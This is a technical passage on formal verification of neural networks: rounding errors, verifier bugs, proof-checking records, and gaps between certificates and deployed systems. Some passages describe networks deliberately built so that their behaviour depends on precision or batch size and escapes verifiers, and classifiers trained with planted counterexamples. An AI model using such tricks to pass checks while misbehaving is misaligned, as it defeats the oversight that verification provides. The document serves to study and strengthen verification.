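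Claims about a single piece $uv^\top$ of a weight matrix are easier to test. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that matters mostly when the model is about to complete an emoticon, and edited it so that the model would more often write "o" after a colon. The edit replaces $u$ with another vector $u'$ and keeps $v$, so it changes the layer's output by $(u'-u)(v\cdot h)$, where $h$ is the vector that enters the matrix. If $v\cdot h=0$ at every position in a text, the edit has no effect on that text. Side effects can therefore occur only on texts without emoticons where $v\cdot h$ is not zero, and a token-swap search could look for them by maximising $|v\cdot h|$. They measured side effects as an average over sampled tokens, and such texts could exist without noticeably raising that average.

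## Checking the certificate itself

In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron network $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ never differs from $x_2$ by more than 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Computers often run networks in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, and there the bound fails at $x_1=1$, $x_2=1-2^{-24}$. The exact sum $x_1+x_2=2-2^{-24}$ needs 25 digits, so the computer rounds it to 2. It then subtracts $x_1-x_2=2^{-24}$ and rounds the result to 2 again. The output exceeds $x_2$ by $1+2^{-24}$, or about 1.00000006.

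### Allowing for rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove a claim or find a counterexample. They darkened a certified image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. Then they found the allowed change that brought the label closest to flipping, and added tiny random changes to try to make rounding errors flip it. They tested 64 images on each of five implementations of the same network and broke the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the implementation that used Winograd's fast method for convolutions, which has larger rounding errors.

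A proof can allow for rounding in advance. Barring overflow and underflow, each operation returns the exact result times $1+\delta$, where $|\delta|\le u$ and $u=2^{-24}$ in single precision. Suppose a neuron adds $n$ products and a bias. Whatever the order of the additions, each term goes through at most $n+1$ roundings, so

$$|\text{computed}-\text{exact}|\le\big((1+u)^{n+1}-1\big)\Big(\sum_i|w_ix_i|+|b|\Big).$$

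With 784 inputs and absolute values that add up to 20, the error is at most 0.00094. ReLU doesn't enlarge it, and later layers pass it on as they do the errors of replacement layers. If they can enlarge it 25-fold, each score may be off by 0.023, plus the later layers' own rounding, so the proof must show that the winning label leads by more than about 0.05. Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel. The largest lead that Jia and Rinard's random changes overturned was 0.00032.

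A fixed safety margin can't replace this calculation. Jia and Rinard warn against assuming that a proof for changes of up to 0.1 is safe for changes of up to 0.09999. They also note that a last layer could multiply the scores by ten million, making rounding noise look like an ordinary lead. The bound above grows with the weights, so it would show that such a lead could be noise.

The order of additions matters too. In single precision, working from left to right, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 but $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. The order that software uses depends on the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depends on such details. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another had 0.11% accuracy when it classified one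 image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested caught the batch-dependent network, but they all missed a network that misbehaves at a different precision from the verifier's and another that reacts only to rare orders of addition. The rare-order network never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier should still have rejected it.

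They suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard. The bound above avoids that search because it holds for every order. For $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ it allows an error of about 4, so a verifier using it could not certify anything that depends on whether the result is 0 or 1. Using the bound still requires knowing the lowest precision in use, and it doesn't cover Winograd's method, which isn't a reordering of the same sum.

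Rounding can break some properties built into the weights but not others. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so a network with non-negative weights and nondecreasing activations stays monotone in floating point, as long as the order of operations is fixed. Invariance to reordering the inputs can fail, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded sum.

Jia and Rinard also describe a way to remove the error completely. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computed sum is off by at most $E$ and $s_0s_1>2E$, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact value.

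Counterexamples need checking too. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly in the domain and recomputed the output with one fixed program. A counterexample whose output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not count against a tool that had claimed a proof.

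### Bugs in the verifier

The competition usually detects a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so false proofs of hard claims can go unnoticed. One entrant, SobolBox, can report a property as proved when its search finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's tables count 204 of them as proofs and list two incorrect results for the tool.

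Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers on claims they knew to be false. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted inputs but resist attacks everywhere else, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Because each of these cases contains a known counterexample, any proof that the network classifies every input in the case correctly is wrong.

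Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and three gave false proofs. With one search strategy, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified 10 of the 20 false claims about networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools used the same library, which assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends, so it gave wrong bounds when windows overlapped. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

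The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, certified 19 of 20 false claims about small vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the fault lay in its connection to an external solver, but they did not find the cause. In that year's competition, Marabou had also reported a proof for every transformer problem.

The circuits of Hadad and colleagues rest on α,β-CROWN in the same way, so their guarantees hold only if it handled those networks correctly.

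### Proof records that a small program can replay

Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, so proving a whole verifier correct is impractical. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recommend that verifiers output their proofs instead, so that only a small checking program has to be trustworthy.

The two-neuron claim shows what such a record contains. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the first and second ReLU, and suppose some input makes $f$ differ from $x_2$ by more than 1. Each row of the table covers one case.

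| Supposed violation | Case | Inequalities to add |
|---|---|---|
| $a-b-x_2>1$ | First neuron off, $a=0$ | $-b-x_2>1,\;\; b\ge0,\;\; x_2\ge-1$ |
| $a-b-x_2>1$ | First neuron on, $a=x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-b>1,\;\; b\ge0,\;\; -x_1\ge-1$ |
| $x_2-a+b>1$ | Second neuron off, $b=0$ | $x_2-a>1,\;\; a\ge0,\;\; -x_2\ge-1$ |
| $x_2-a+b>1$ | Second neuron on, $b=x_1-x_2$ | $x_1-a>1,\;\; a\ge0,\;\; -x_1\ge-1$ |

In every row the inequalities add up to $0>0$, so no violation exists. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every unsolvable set of linear inequalities has a refutation of this kind, possibly after multiplying some of them by positive numbers. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything, that each inequality applies in its case, and that the sum is impossible. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases.

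Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof records to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their checker compares the root of the proof with the original question, then goes through the tree of cases. If numerical error has made the proof of one case invalid, the checker warns the user that the case failed, and another solver can redo only that case.

Marabou's own checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so its results were open to the same doubts as the verifier's. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics the checker relies on, including Farkas' lemma. An earlier report on that work, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes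 both checking with unlimited precision and several modes that trade some reliability for scale.

Proof size is the other obstacle. Verifiers store many intermediate results that the finished proof never uses, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proof records as a longer-term goal for the competition. Newer verifiers that give only probabilistic guarantees also lack proof checking, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025).

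A perfect checker would accept the four-row proof, and the single-precision network would still break the claim, because the proof concerns real numbers.

### Answers from numerical solvers

A semidefinite programming solver returns a matrix with small errors in its entries, so the matrix represents a slightly different polynomial. For the earlier quartic $1+x+3x^2-x^3+x^4$, setting the free entry $t$ to −1 gives a valid matrix, but at $t=-1.0000001$ the determinant is about −0.00000095. The matrix then has a negative eigenvalue and doesn't prove that the quartic is a sum of squares.

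The fix is to round $t$ to a nearby fraction, recompute the other entries exactly from the coefficients, and test the matrix in exact arithmetic. This works easily when small changes to $t$ keep the matrix valid, as they do around $t=0$. If the polynomial is zero at some point, every valid matrix has a zero eigenvalue, and careless rounding usually invalidates the certificate.

The homotopy method of Alexandr and colleagues can lose the nearest solution if the program jumps from one path to another. Certified tracking would use interval arithmetic to prove at each step that the computed point stays close to one particular path. Counting the solutions can also reveal a loss. For their cubing networks with 8 inputs and 6 hidden neurons, the formula gives 189 solutions for typical weights, so a program that finds only 188 has lost one.

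### From the certified network to the system in use

A certificate covers one set of weights, so after fine-tuning or quantisation the developer has to repeat the proof, bound the difference between the original and changed networks, or prove the claim for all weights within some distance of the original ones. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse such changes in the weights. A network that is monotone because its weights are non-negative stays monotone after quantisation if the scheme can represent zero exactly, because rounding then makes no weight negative.

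A certificate covers the inputs the network receives, which preprocessing can make different from the original image or text. Many image pipelines divide pixel values by a constant before passing them to the network. If the constant is 0.25, a certificate for changes of up to 0.01 at the network's input covers changes of only up to 0.0025 in the image. In a text system, a certificate for all sequences of four tokens doesn't apply if the software adds a twenty-token instruction to every message. Different spellings, spaces and invisible characters also produce different tokens, so a claim about "every way of asking this question" needs a proof that covers all the resulting sequences.

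Many language models choose each token at random, in proportion to the softmax probabilities. A certificate that one token always scores highest then gives only a probability. If the token leads each of the $V-1$ others by at least $m$, its probability is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{-m}}.$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a logit lead of 10 guarantees the top token a probability of only 30%. A lead of 20 guarantees 99.99%, but over a thousand tokens the chance of sampling a different token at least once could still be about 10%.

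When a model uses tools, their results become part of its next input. A certificate for one step covers a whole session only if every possible tool result leads to another input in the certificate's domain. For a model with web search, that domain must include inputs containing almost any text. Some claims are easier to prove by analysing the program that surrounds the model. If that program has no function for sending email, the analysis can show that the system never sends email, whatever the weights are.

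Finally, the formal property may not match what people meant. A model that satisfies "The first token is always a refusal" can still refuse and then help. Mistakes in the file that states the property can be just as serious. If a typo puts an input's lower limit above its upper limit, the domain is empty and any claim about all inputs in it is true. A simple safeguard is to check that a known input lies in the domain and that the verifier rejects a claim known to be false there. Ladner and colleagues report that the older format for stating properties had no precise syntax, so each tool read it with its own program and accepted slightly different files. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

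### A complete certificate for the two-neuron network

The real-number proof gives a tolerance of 1. The program rounds three times, once for each of the two sums and once for the final subtraction. All the results lie between −2 and 2, where single-precision rounding is off by at most $2^{-24}$. The computed output is therefore within $3\times2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000018, of the exact one.

| Item | Entry |
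|---|---|
| Network | $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with these exact weights |
| Domain | All pairs of single-precision numbers from −1 to 1, about $4.5\times10^{18}$ pairs |
| Property | The computed output stays close to $x_2$ |
| Tolerance | 1.000001 |
| Method | Four cases over the real numbers, plus the rounding bound |
| Arithmetic | Single precision, rounding to the nearest number |
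| Proof record | The four-row table and the three-rounding argument, which anyone can check by hand |
| Strongest failed search | The four corners and $(1,\,1-2^{-24})$, where the largest gap is 1.00000006 |
| Not claimed | That $x_2$ is a good description of $f$: the error can be as large as $x_2$ itself |
| Void if | The weights, the precision, the rounding rule or the input scale change |

A search of five points is weak, but the proof limits the gap to 1.00000018, so a stronger search could raise the gap found by at most 0.00000012.

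The conditions in the last row matter even for a network this small. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap at $(1,\,1-2^{-11})$ is 1.0005. If fine-tuning changes the first output weight from 1 to 1.01, the gap at $(1,1)$ is 1.02. If another program passes in pixel values from 0 to 255, the gap at $(255,255)$ is 255.
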